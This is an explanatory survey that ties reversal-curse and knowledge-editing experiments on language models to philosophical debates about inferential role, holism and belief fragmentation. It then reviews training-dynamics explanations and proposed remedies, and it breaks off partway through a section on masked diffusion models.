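# Reversal failures and unpropagated knowledge edits as evidence on inferential integration in language models

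## Inferential role, holism and integrated knowledge

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models answer factual questions well enough that people often describe them as knowing things. One way to examine this knowledge is to test whether a model that has a given fact also has the facts that follow from it. Researchers have found two kinds of failure. A model that learns "A is B" from its training text often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A", which is called the reversal curse. And when researchers change a model's internal parameters so that it gives a new answer to some question (a knowledge edit), the model often keeps other answers that the new fact rules out. The other facts that should change along with the edited one are called its ripple effects.

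These failures interest philosophers because, according to one influential family of theories, a word's meaning consists in the inferences that speakers make with it, or ought to make. If those theories are right, a system with large gaps in its inferences might only partly understand the words it produces. Whether the gaps in language models support that conclusion depends on several notions that people often confuse.

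### Meaning as role in inference

Role semantics is the family of theories on which meaning consists, wholly or partly, in inferential role. The inferential role of a word or sentence is the pattern of inferences it takes part in, both what it follows from and what follows from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* presents the view as a refinement of Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use. A hammer and the expression "um" both have a use but no meaning, so role semantics counts only use in inference.

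Someone who learns that a gunman deliberately killed a president for political reasons may conclude that the gunman "assassinated" the president. From that, she may conclude that the president died, is not alive now, and did not die of pneumonia. Other inferences only rearrange the people involved. If Leon Czolgosz assassinated William McKinley, then McKinley's assassin was Czolgosz, and the man Czolgosz assassinated was McKinley. On the simplest version of the theory, a full list of such inferences would give the meaning of "assassinated", and understanding the word means being prepared to make them. Strictly speaking, only sentences serve as premises and conclusions, so a word's role is its stable contribution to the roles of the sentences that contain it.

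The usual arguments for role semantics start from differences in meaning that reference doesn't capture. "Table salt" and "sodium chloride" refer to the same stuff, yet a person who knows both expressions can rationally accept that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does. She uses the two expressions in different inferences, and role semantics counts that as a difference in meaning. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, adds that scientific terms such as "force", "mass" and "momentum" have no definitions in independent vocabulary, so students learn them together, by using them to solve problems. Jerry Fodor and LePore (1998), who have long argued against role semantics, describe some version of it as close to universally accepted in linguistics, philosophy and the cognitive sciences. One of their illustrations is "kill", which on this view means what it does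 partly because "x killed y" licenses "y died".

Theorists disagree about what an inferential role includes. "Short-armed" roles include only transitions between sentences or between thoughts. "Long-armed" roles also include the perceptions that prompt a thought and the actions that follow from it. Other theorists treat the internal role as one factor in meaning and reference to things in the world as a second. A model that has learned from text alone has, at most, short-armed roles, so experiments on its inferences bear most directly on theories that give those roles a large part in determining meaning.

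### Dispositions and norms

Being "prepared" to make an inference can mean two different things. Some theorists, including Gilbert Harman, treat it as a psychological fact about what a person does infer or would infer. In a paper partly reproduced in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Harman holds that the content of a concept depends on its functional role in a person's psychology. On his account, if P and R immediately imply Q for a person, and she accepts P and R and considers whether Q, she is strongly disposed to accept Q unless she comes to reject P or R. If two claims are immediately inconsistent for her, then once she accepts one she is strongly disposed not to accept the other without giving up the first.

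Two details of this definition matter for tests on language models. The disposition operates only when the person considers the question, so she need not already hold every consequence of her beliefs. Harman also allows other factors to override it, so one missed inference does not show that the disposition is absent. Block similarly counts counterfactual uses as part of a thought's role, which includes what the thought would have led to had other states been different, as well as what it did lead to.

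Dispositional theories have a well-known problem with error. People mistake coyotes for dogs, and they make bad inferences as reliably as good ones. If every disposition belongs to the role, mistakes become part of the meaning. Block mentions the reply that a theory could idealise away error, much as the law of free fall ignores friction, but he treats how to do this as an open question.

The other group takes roles to be norms about which inferences a speaker ought to make or may make, whatever she in fact does. Wilfrid Sellars suggests, in one of the *Inference and Meaning Passages*, that a term gets its meaning from the inferences it licenses. Some of these are formally valid, which means they are good because of their logical shape, and others are materially valid, which means they are good because of what the words in them mean. Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*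 gives an example of material validity that anticipates the reversal experiments fairly closely, the inference from "Pittsburgh is to the West of Princeton" to "Princeton is to the ...". For Brandom, endorsing that step is part of mastering "west" and "east" and takes no special skill in logic. He also cites the young Gottlob Frege, who held that "the Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and its passive counterpart share their conceptual content because they yield the same conclusions when combined with the same additional premises.

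Brandom's example of responding without inferential role is a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things. The parrot responds reliably, but it does not treat "That's red" as incompatible with "That's green", or as a consequence of "That's scarlet". Brandom concludes that the parrot has no concept of red, and that nobody can have just one concept, because grasping any concept consists in mastering at least some of its inferential relations to others. In his later lectures, *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he describes understanding an utterance as knowing what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it and what it is incompatible with.

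A missing inference has different implications under these two versions. If roles are dispositions, a speaker who lacks the inference has a different role for the word, and so perhaps a different meaning. If roles are norms, her failure counts against her grasp of the word. The word keeps its role, because one speaker's failure does not change what speakers ought to infer. Normative theorists still have reason to care about large gaps, since Brandom holds that having a concept at all requires practical mastery of some inferences.

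### Meaning holism

Meaning holism is the view that an expression's meaning depends on its links to all, or very many, other expressions in the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) contrasts it with atomism and molecularism. Atomists hold that each word has its meaning independently of every other word. Molecularists hold that a word's meaning depends on a comparatively small set of others, as when "kill" depends on "cause" and "die".

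A short argument leads from role semantics towards holism. Its first premise is that some of an expression's inferential properties belong to its meaning, and its second is that if some do, all do. It follows that all of them do. Inferential links connect "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia", and such chains eventually connect any word with any other. Atomists reject the first premise and molecularists the second. Molecularists must then find a principled line between inferences that constitute a meaning and those that merely reflect what people happen to believe. That line looks like the distinction between analytic truths, which hold by virtue of meaning, and synthetic ones, and W. V. Quine persuaded many philosophers that no one can draw that distinction.

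The argument has gaps. Block points out that a role theorist may count only some inferences as determining meaning, for instance those that a thinker finds compelling without further support, or those that explain the rest of a word's use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also identifies a missing step in arguments that reach holism just by refuting its rivals. Those arguments show, at best, that the factors that determine meanings are connected. Concluding that the meanings all shift together requires the substantive assumption that every change in those factors changes meaning. Theories other than role semantics can also lead to holism. The same entry lists theories that explain meaning by the distribution of words in a body of text, an approach it links to large language models.

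Critics of holism object that if all of a person's inferences with a word fix its meaning, then changing one belief changes the meanings of all her words. Strictly speaking, she could never come to reject a claim she used to accept, because the claim she now rejects would differ in content from the one she accepted. Some holists answer that similar meanings are enough for communication and for changes of mind. Others adopt the normative version, on which the inferences a speaker should make with "gold" stay fairly stable while her opinions about gold change.

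### Integration and fragmentation

Inferential integration is the degree to which a change in one stored belief carries through to the beliefs it entails or rules out. A person who hears that her flight leaves from a different airport and changes her taxi and hotel bookings shows much more integration than someone who can name the new airport but still goes to the old one. For a language model, "belief" here means information that the model stores and uses in its answers. Whether a model has beliefs in any fuller sense is a separate question.

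Integration and holism are easy to confuse because writers describe both in terms of changes that spread. Holism is a thesis about what fixes a meaning, whereas integration is the extent to which changing one belief leads to changes in others. The two are independent, so an atomist can accept that some people revise their beliefs thoroughly, and a holist can accept that others revise hardly anything. On the strict holist view, changing one belief shifts the meanings of a person's words even if she draws no consequences from the change. A finding that new facts fail to spread through a language model is therefore not by itself a counterexample to meaning holism.

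Fragmentation is the state in which information is available for answering some questions but not others that logically depend on it. The idea comes from work on human belief. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, applies it to people who have information available for some of the purposes that guide behaviour but not all. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and Information Access*, argue that a list of what a person knows cannot explain what she does unless it also specifies the conditions under which she can access each item. Their abstract gives the example of a word puzzle whose solver knows the answer word and uses it easily in conversation, but does not think of it when given the puzzle. They propose describing a mental state with an access table, a function that assigns to each purpose, or each way of eliciting information, the information available for it. In such a table,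 "What did Czolgosz do to McKinley?" and "Who was McKinley's assassin?" could have different entries, although the same fact answers both.

Some fragmentation is normal. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* notes that ordinary thinkers do not know everything that follows from what they believe, which Robert Stalnaker attributed partly to the division of our beliefs into separate states. The article contrasts his approach with one based on how representations are processed, so a missed consequence does not necessarily mean that beliefs are stored separately. The philosopher Schwarz discusses chess moves whose consequences he failed to see, and describes his problem as one of access rather than ignorance. He finds fragmentation models promising but calls them a crude simplification.

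Fragmentation describes a system at one time, while integration is seen in how the system responds to change. A badly fragmented system is likely to integrate information badly, because a revision to one store may never reach the others. Poor integration is weaker evidence of fragmentation, since a system could keep all its information in one place and still fail to revise its beliefs because nothing prompts it to work out what follows.

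### The case of Mrs T

*Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (Stich, 1983) gives the classic example of a sentence that has lost its inferential links. Mrs T was a real person whom Stich's family employed when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics, and the assassination of President McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she would recount its history and explain its political effects. In her seventies her memory began to fail. She first forgot recent events, then the difference between the Senate and the House, and eventually who George Washington was.

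Stich reconstructs a conversation from some weeks before her death. Someone asks her what happened to McKinley, and she replies that he was assassinated. She does not remember whether he is alive or dead. She cannot say what an assassination is, whether an assassinated person dies, what dying is, or whether she herself has died. When asked again what happened to McKinley, she again answers correctly. Stich asked many people whether she believed, at that time, that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly everyone said no.

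Stich idealises the case by supposing that the disease erased Mrs T's memories but left her reasoning unaffected. The sentence about McKinley then keeps all its causal potential, since it would combine with her other beliefs as before if someone could restore them. She has lost only those surrounding beliefs. Stich's target is the theory that a mental state counts as a particular belief because of its potential causal interactions. The case is awkward for that theory, which implies that Mrs T still has her old belief. He takes the case to show that when we ascribe beliefs, we consider the whole network of related beliefs that a person actually has.

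Less drastic cases suggest the same conclusion. Stich's eight-year-old son could assert that E = mc², but Stich was strongly inclined to think that the belief behind the words differed radically from the one a physicist would express with them. This evidence consists of intuitions about how to describe people, however. Stich warns that such intuitions shift with how the question is framed, and he does not rest his case on them alone.

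A holist need not fully accept the verdict on Mrs T. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport (2002) prefers to treat the matter as one of degree, in contrast to Stich's claim that a person with a single isolated belief has no beliefs at all. He argues that an isolated belief is still a belief but has little role, and that each belief means more as others accumulate around it. This seems a more useful way to think about language models, whose failures are rarely as complete as Mrs T's. Their failures also differ in kind, because a model that cannot reverse a fact about McKinley will usually answer questions about death and assassination well. The model has the neighbouring information, and the puzzle is why it does not use it.

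### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

How a model comes to hold a fact affects what it can do with it. Most large language models are autoregressive, which means that their developers train them to predict each token from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For a text of n tokens, the model's probability for the whole is a product of predictions, one per token:

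P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters of the network, to lower the sum of −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the training text. Each term is small when the model gave high probability to the token that came next, and large when it gave low probability. The sum does not measure truth or entailment. Training a model on a sentence directly makes the sentence's tokens more likely in that order. Any effect on the sentences it entails is indirect, and arises because the same weights also produce the model's predictions for those sentences.

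A fact is in the weights if the model has stored it in its parameters and can give the answer without help from the question. Ordinary training on text can put a fact there, and so can a knowledge edit. A fact is in context if the user supplies it in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. Supplying a fact this way doesn't change the weights, so the model no longer has it once the prompt is gone, unless the weights already held it.

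Suppose someone wants a model to treat it as true that McKinley survived the shooting. She can state this in the prompt and ask who was president at the end of 1901, or she can edit the model's weights and ask the question alone. Theodore Roosevelt took office because McKinley died, so in both cases the model should no longer answer "Roosevelt". In the first case the premise is in the prompt, while in the second the model has to retrieve it before using it. If the model succeeds with the prompt but fails with the edit, it can evidently make the inference, and the failure comes from how it stored or retrieves the premise.

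Where "is" expresses identity, "B is A" follows from "A is B" in one step. A model that can state the fact when asked about A but not when asked about B therefore appears to fit the definition of fragmentation. A model that accepts an edit but still gives answers that the new fact rules out appears to have changed one belief without changing the others that depend on it, which would indicate low integration. Neither task requires much reasoning from a person who understands the words, so the errors may seem to come from missing connections in what the model has learned.

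## Experiments that train a fact in one order and test it in the other

A model's training text may contain both "A is B" and "B is A", so testing the model on facts from that text can't show whether it infers the second from the first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by fine-tuning existing models on sentences about people they had invented, so they knew which order each model had seen. Their paper gave the effect its name, and later researchers have reused its design and sometimes its data.

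### Invented celebrities

For the main experiment, GPT-4 generated names and descriptions, which the researchers paired at random, intending each description to fit exactly one person. The facts came in three groups of 30. Name-first facts always had the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Description-first facts had the opposite order, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Facts in the third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers did not test the model on this group and included it only so that the model could learn that such facts occur in both orders. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, which made 900 short documents for each one-order group.

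The researchers then gave each model ten new prompts per fact in each direction. For description-first facts, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right name for 96.7% of prompts containing the description, but the right description for 0.1% of prompts containing the name. For name-first facts, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse, where picking at random among the 30 names in the group would have given 3.3%. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the researchers required an exact match, which is harder with a long description than with a name.

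A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something, since the correct name might have become more likely without becoming its top answer. To test this, Berglund and colleagues prompted the models with the descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. None of the 12 runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3, showed a statistically significant difference, so the test found no evidence that training had made the reverse answer more likely. The correct name had a slightly lower average log-probability than the wrong one in 11 runs, which gives no reason to expect that a larger sample would reveal a weak effect. These 11 results are not independent, however, because the runs share the same 30 facts.

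Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to get models to reverse the facts, and none worked. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and neither the paraphrases nor the facts shown in both orders helped. The researchers also varied the training settings, repeated the test on Llama-7b, and built a larger dataset of 40,000 documents with 100 facts per group. After training on that dataset, a small GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. All of these variations used short, isolated sentences, and the researchers acknowledge that an untried setup might succeed. The models could make the inference itself, since GPT-3 reversed the same statements almost perfectly when they appeared in the prompt.

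### Real parents and reversed instructions

The second experiment used real people and no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it identified them 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name him when asked for her son.

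The 79% covers all the parents the researchers asked about, while the 33% covers only pairs whose parent GPT-4 had already named. Within those pairs, GPT-4's score on the parent question is 100% by construction. This guarantees an advantage for the parent question, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

A chart caption in the paper also gives a figure of 28% for GPT-4 on the child question. The 33% figure counts a question as a success if at least one of ten answers names the celebrity. The researchers allowed ten answers because a sibling would also be a correct answer to "Name a child of" the parent. For GPT-3.5, the caption reports the mean over ten answers. The 28% is probably the same measure for GPT-4, although the paper doesn't state this.

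The experiment is only suggestive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. Berglund and colleagues suspect that it had fewer sentences that name the parent before the child, which would produce the gap if models do not reverse facts. GPT-4's developers may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals, so the researchers tested the original Llama models, which had no such training. These models were also much better at naming a person's parent than a parent's child.

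A third experiment also used fine-tuning, but on instructions without the word "is". One dataset contained instructions of the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and the other contained "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>", which asks for the same behaviour. Each dataset had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the model also saw the question followed by its answer, which demonstrated how to follow the instruction. The test used the other 100. Llama models of three sizes scored above 80% when the instruction had put the question first, and below 7% when it had put the answer first. The authors attribute the few correct answers in the second case to chance, since a model can sometimes get the right answer by giving a related one from its training. The 1,000 demonstrations therefore had not taught the models to follow answer-first instructions in new cases.

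### Evidence from ordinary training

Fine-tuning on a few thousand invented sentences is unlike pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much adding a given sequence to the training data would change the probability of a given output. It uses the trained weights, so the model does not have to be retrained.

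Grosse and colleagues found that the training sequences with the most influence on the completion "George Washington", given the prompt "The first President of the United States was", consistently mentioned the first president before Washington's name. They then tested invented facts, including one about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and Pfaff's name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence considerably. Deleting the words about the presidency did not change the remaining influence, so it apparently came from the name alone. They found the same pattern for a made-up substance called gleem.

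Order also mattered for translation. When a prompt required translating English into Mandarin, passages with the English first had much more influence than the same passages with the Mandarin first. In one example, putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence score from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone scored 0.020.

These results extend the finding beyond fine-tuning, but they are estimates. Influence functions describe how a model responds to small changes around its final weights, and Grosse and colleagues caution that models might learn to generalise across word orders through processes the method doesn't capture.

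### Whether "A is B" states an identity

Berglund and colleagues describe the failure as one of basic logical deduction. Identity is symmetric, so if A = B, then B = A. But "is" can also express predication, which attributes a property to a subject. "Socrates is mortal" does not imply that anything mortal is Socrates. If a model treated "is" as predication, it would be reasonable for it not to reverse the statement.

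In the comments on *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, one reader objected that the "is" of membership cannot be reversed. Another replied that only one person was the ninth chancellor of Germany, so a question about who held that position has only one answer.

The reply seems right about the invented celebrities. Let D(x) mean that x directed "A Journey Through Time", and let b be Daphne Barrington. A bare predication means only D(b), which leaves open whether there were other directors. "The director" adds that there were none, so for every x, if D(x), then x = b. Barrington is therefore the only correct answer to "Who directed it?", whether or not the original "is" counts as an identity. The inference depends on uniqueness, which the researchers built into their descriptions.

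The models also failed to reverse description-first sentences, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". These failures are even harder to explain away, because the words after "is" name a person and do not attribute a general property to anyone.

Predication would also leave the log-probability result unexplained. Someone who learns that Barrington is a director should think her a somewhat better answer to "Name a director" than a person they know nothing about. Berglund and colleagues point out that writers vary their word order, so a corpus that contains a fact in one order is more likely to contain it in the other. A model that had learned this regularity would raise the probability of the reversed sentence, even without treating it as a logical consequence. Berglund and colleagues also caution that models learn to predict what people write, so a model could in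 principle have inferred the reverse without producing it.

The parent questions involve a different inference, because getting from "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" requires replacing "mother" with "son" as well as exchanging the names. This inference depends on what the relation words mean, so it is closer to Brandom's step from "west" to "east" than to the symmetry of identity. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) state in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that if training presents A as standing in relation R to B, a fair test asks about the inverse relation, from B to A. Simply exchanging A and B may produce a sentence that doesn't follow. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) accordingly separates symmetric relations, which are their own inverses, from pairs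 such as husband and wife.

### Multiple-choice questions

The original tests required models to produce the missing name or description. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, added multiple-choice questions with four options. They fine-tuned six chat models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families on facts from the original dataset, each stated in only one order. The table gives the range of scores across the six models, in per cent. For open questions, the score is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's response, so a wrong description can earn a few points for common words. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25%.

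| Order in training | Open question, trained order | Open question, reverse order | Multiple choice, trained order | Multiple choice, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 91.5–97.4 | 0.3–3.9 | 65.3–74.7 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2 | 4.9–11.1 | 22.3–31.4 | 24.2–28.2 |

The models showed the reversal curse on open questions. When the training facts put the name before the description, however, the models did about as well on reversed multiple-choice questions as on those in the trained order. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize that the name and the description refer to the same person, and that the difficulty lies in recalling information backwards.

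A model could answer a reversed question about a name-first fact using only the trained direction. The question supplies the description and offers four names, so the model could take each name, recall the description that followed it in training, and choose the name whose description matches. Success therefore shows that the model can use the stored fact to answer a reversed question, but not that it has a link from the description to the name.

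For description-first facts, the models usually gave the right name when asked an open question, such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but did no better than guessing when they had to pick the name from four options. The order of the question matched the training, and only the format had changed. In terms of Elga and Rayo's access tables, the fact is available for one way of asking and unavailable for another, even without a reversal.

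Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "thinking bias", a tendency to begin recall from names. They asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. Between 70.5% and 100% of the facts that the fine-tuned models wrote had a name as their subject. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that Xavier Pendleton did and chose him. Starting from a name helps little when the model has only been trained to go from descriptions to names. The chat models without this fine-tuning showed the same preference with real celebrities. In an analysis of the models' attention patterns, names also affected the chosen answer more than descriptions did.

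Lin and colleagues extended training from 3 passes through the data to 20, and then added worked multiple-choice questions about other invented people, but neither change removed the problem. The extra questions improved performance on the people they covered but left it near chance for everyone else. Lin and colleagues do not claim to know where the bias comes from, and they did not test the leading commercial models of the time.

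### Tests on newer models

Recent models still show reversal failures when researchers control the order of training. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned three autoregressive models in one direction only, on facts linking parents to children, facts linking people to descriptions, and a more varied set of relations. Qwen-3.5, the newest of the three, scored between 81.3% and 100% in the trained direction and between 0% and 3% in reverse. Qwen-2.5 also stayed below 3% in reverse. Llama-3.1 did better on one task, scoring 15.9% when it had to name the parent after training from parent to child.

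The paper describes Qwen-3.5 as oriented towards reasoning and concludes that such models do not automatically escape the reversal curse. But the test limited each answer to 32 tokens, which left the model little room to reason in writing before answering. The result shows that Qwen-3.5 could not retrieve the reversed fact directly, but it is weaker evidence about what the model could do with more room to reason.

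On facts from ordinary training, the gap is now much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the second of two entities in the source text, and a reverse question asks for the first. If the source says that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club, the direct question asks where Oasis played their first show, and the reverse question asks which band played its first show at the Boardwalk.

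Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. These figures include only facts that a model had proved able to recall, usually by completing the original passage. This selection favours direct questions because completing the passage, like answering a direct question, requires supplying the second entity. The bias is probably small for GPT-5, since the strongest models passed this check for 95–98% of the facts.

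When Calderon and colleagues let GPT-5 reason before answering, the gap between directions fell from 9 percentage points to 2. The disadvantage on reverse questions also disappeared in multiple-choice tests, where nine models did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well in both directions. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions and sometimes fail to recall it. But the multiple-choice scores, like Lin and colleagues' results, may also have another explanation, because the options let a model start from the entity that came first in training.

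Well-known facts appear in many documents, often in both orders, so neither the 9-point gap nor GPT-4's earlier 33% measures how well a model reverses a fact it has seen in only one order. In the discussion under Berglund, Tong and colleagues' post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a co-author gave the appearance of facts in both orders as a reason to think the reversal curse matters little in practice, and added that people had used these models for some time without noticing it. A model can answer most reverse questions about familiar facts and still fail almost all of them about new facts it was trained on in only one order.

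Another participant in that discussion suggested that a network may store separate versions of the same fact for different contexts, and called such facts "denormalized", a term from database design. As another commenter explained, a denormalized database copies a family's address into each member's record instead of keeping one shared entry that could be corrected once for everyone. The experiments are consistent with this idea, but they measure only answers and probabilities, not how the network stores facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) links success on reverse questions to whether the model ever had to predict, during training, the entity that those questions ask for.

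## Why next-token training stores a fact in one direction, and what repairs change

The loss function of an autoregressive model explains much of the reversal curse. The sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" contains a name, A, followed by a description, B. If we ignore "is", the sentence adds two terms to the loss, −log P(A) and −log P(B | A). Lowering them makes the name more likely at the start of a sentence and the description more likely after the name. A reverse question depends on P(A | B), the probability of the name after the description, which appears in neither term.

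For a person who reads the sentence as information about which name goes with which description, Bayes' rule connects the two conditional probabilities:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description)

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names. After learning the fact, she assigns the description a probability of 0.9 given the name Barrington and 0.0001 given each of the other names. The probability that the description belongs to Barrington is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.0001), or about 0.9, so she can infer the name from the description without a separate lesson.

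A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings. Bayes' rule can give the probability that a sentence ending in B began with A, but not the probability that a sentence beginning with B continues with A. A model can therefore give "A is B" a high probability and "B is A" a low one without inconsistency. Although the two sentences report the same fact, the training loss has no term that accounts for this.

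In principle, a model could apply Bayes' rule when it answers, by recalling what follows each candidate name. This is feasible with four multiple-choice options, but an open question has far too many candidates to try.

### A memory with two words

A matrix that turns the vector for one word into the vector for another is a very simple associative memory. Let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), written as columns. The matrix that stores "A leads to B" is

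```
M = | 0  0 |
    | 1  0 |
```

Multiplying M by A gives (0, 1), which is B, but multiplying M by B gives (0, 0). The lower-left entry maps A to B, while the upper-right entry, which would map B to A, is zero. In a sense the information is there, because flipping the matrix across its diagonal gives one that maps B to A. But a network answers by using its weights in one direction, without flipping them.

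Next-token training produces this kind of matrix. The model converts its output scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total of the exponentiated scores, so if all four entries start at zero, each word has a probability of 1/2 after either input. One gradient step of size 1 on −log P(B | A) raises B's score after A to 0.5 and lowers A's score after A to −0.5, so P(B | A) rises to about 0.73. The entries for B as an input do not change, because B was never an input, so P(A | B) stays at 1/2. Jeon and colleagues prove that, for a vocabulary of any size, P(B | A) approaches 1 as training continues, while P(A | B) stays at one divided by the number of words.

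Real networks don't give every word its own perpendicular vector, so training on one input can spill over to others. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this spillover helps with the reverse direction. In its simplest model, words have random vectors that are only roughly perpendicular. The paper proves that with enough dimensions, the loss in the trained direction can become arbitrarily small while the loss in the reverse direction stays large, even if the training data contain every other pair in both orders.

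They prove a similar result for a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The model trains on three-token sentences, each made up of an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 for trained sentences but never rises above chance for reversals left out of training. The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because in this simplified model each entity has its own row of weights and the relation word does not affect the prediction, so nothing the model learns from other pairs could help.

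Zhu and colleagues got the same result in a larger experiment without these restrictions. They trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the 60 reversals. The researchers also measured how strongly each entity, as an input, supported its partner as the next token. This support was large in every trained direction and close to zero in the untrained ones.

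The argument extends to inferences that combine facts. Under further restrictive assumptions, Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" does not learn to go directly from A to C. It could still reach C by writing out B first, because it was trained on both steps. On this account, the reversal curse is one case of a broader limit, which is that training directly strengthens only the transitions that occur in the text, not those that follow from them.

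One possible remedy is a symmetric loss, which would reward a model for both directions of a statement whenever either appeared in training. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a loss might also teach a model trained on "John is tall" to produce "tall is John". To avoid this, the loss would have to distinguish statements that can be reversed from those that can't.

### Sentences that link an entity to itself

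The reverse weight can still grow without any reversed sentences. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, study a one-layer transformer whose weight matrix has the same layout as the toy memory, with a block of entries in place of each number. The lower-left block maps the entities that come first in the training facts to those that come second, and the upper-right block maps the second back to the first. Ma and colleagues prove that training on forward facts alone stores the correct pairings in the lower-left block and leaves the upper-right block at zero, so the model gives every candidate answer to a reverse question the same score.

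In this proof, Ma and colleagues assume that the model already represents the two relations as opposites, with the vector for the reverse relation equal to the negative of the vector for the forward one. This idealises what pretraining might teach a model about "husband" and "wife". The theorem therefore implies that a model can encode the link between two relations and still be unable to reverse a fact.

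Their remedy, the identity bridge, adds sentences that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but Ma and colleagues prove that the same one-layer model, trained on the forward facts and the identity sentences, gives the correct reverse answer a higher score than any other entity.

The explanation lies in which solution gradient descent prefers when many would fit the data. In this model it tends towards a matrix with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and is low when a few simple patterns can account for all its entries. A two-by-two example shows the effect. Suppose the forward fact requires the A-to-B entry to be 1, and call the B-to-A entry x. With no other requirements, the nuclear norm is smallest when x and the two remaining entries are all 0. Now suppose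 identity sentences require the A-to-A and B-to-B entries to be 1 as well:

```
M = | 1  x |
    | 1  1 |
```

The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x = 1, so the simplest way to fit the rest is now to fill in the reverse link. The example leaves out the relation words, which the full model needs to choose between A and B.

Ma and colleagues then tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. They matched real names at random to make 100 pairs of spouses, and did the same for parents and children. Accuracy on reverse questions stayed near zero when they trained the model on forward facts alone, but rose to about 50% on both tasks when they added the identity bridge.

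The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work in this experiment, so the researchers replaced it with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Repeating the forward facts six times gave the best results. The model then learned that "Alice's husband" has the name Bob and the wife Alice, and that "Bob" also has the name Bob. To answer the test question about Bob's wife, it had to transfer a property from one description of a person to another. A logician would call this substituting identicals, but the result does not establish that the model represents it that way.

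The effect is also fragile. The training sentences encouraged the model to repeat the name in the question and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. It learned this shortcut within a few steps, and the shortcut continued to compete with the correct answer. Accuracy on reverse questions was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only about 10% when they were three tokens long. Accuracy also varied with weight decay, a training setting that favours small weights and, in this case, simpler matrices. These results weaken the claim that an autoregressive model must train on a fact in both directions, but they come from a small model and a carefully chosen format.

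### Why filling in blanks helps

A masked diffusion model generates text by starting from blanks and filling them in over several rounds. During training, a random share of the tokens in each sentence is hidden, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The sentence "A is B" can therefore become "___ is B", which requires the model to predict A from B. Researchers often use this to explain why such models suffer less from the reversal curse.

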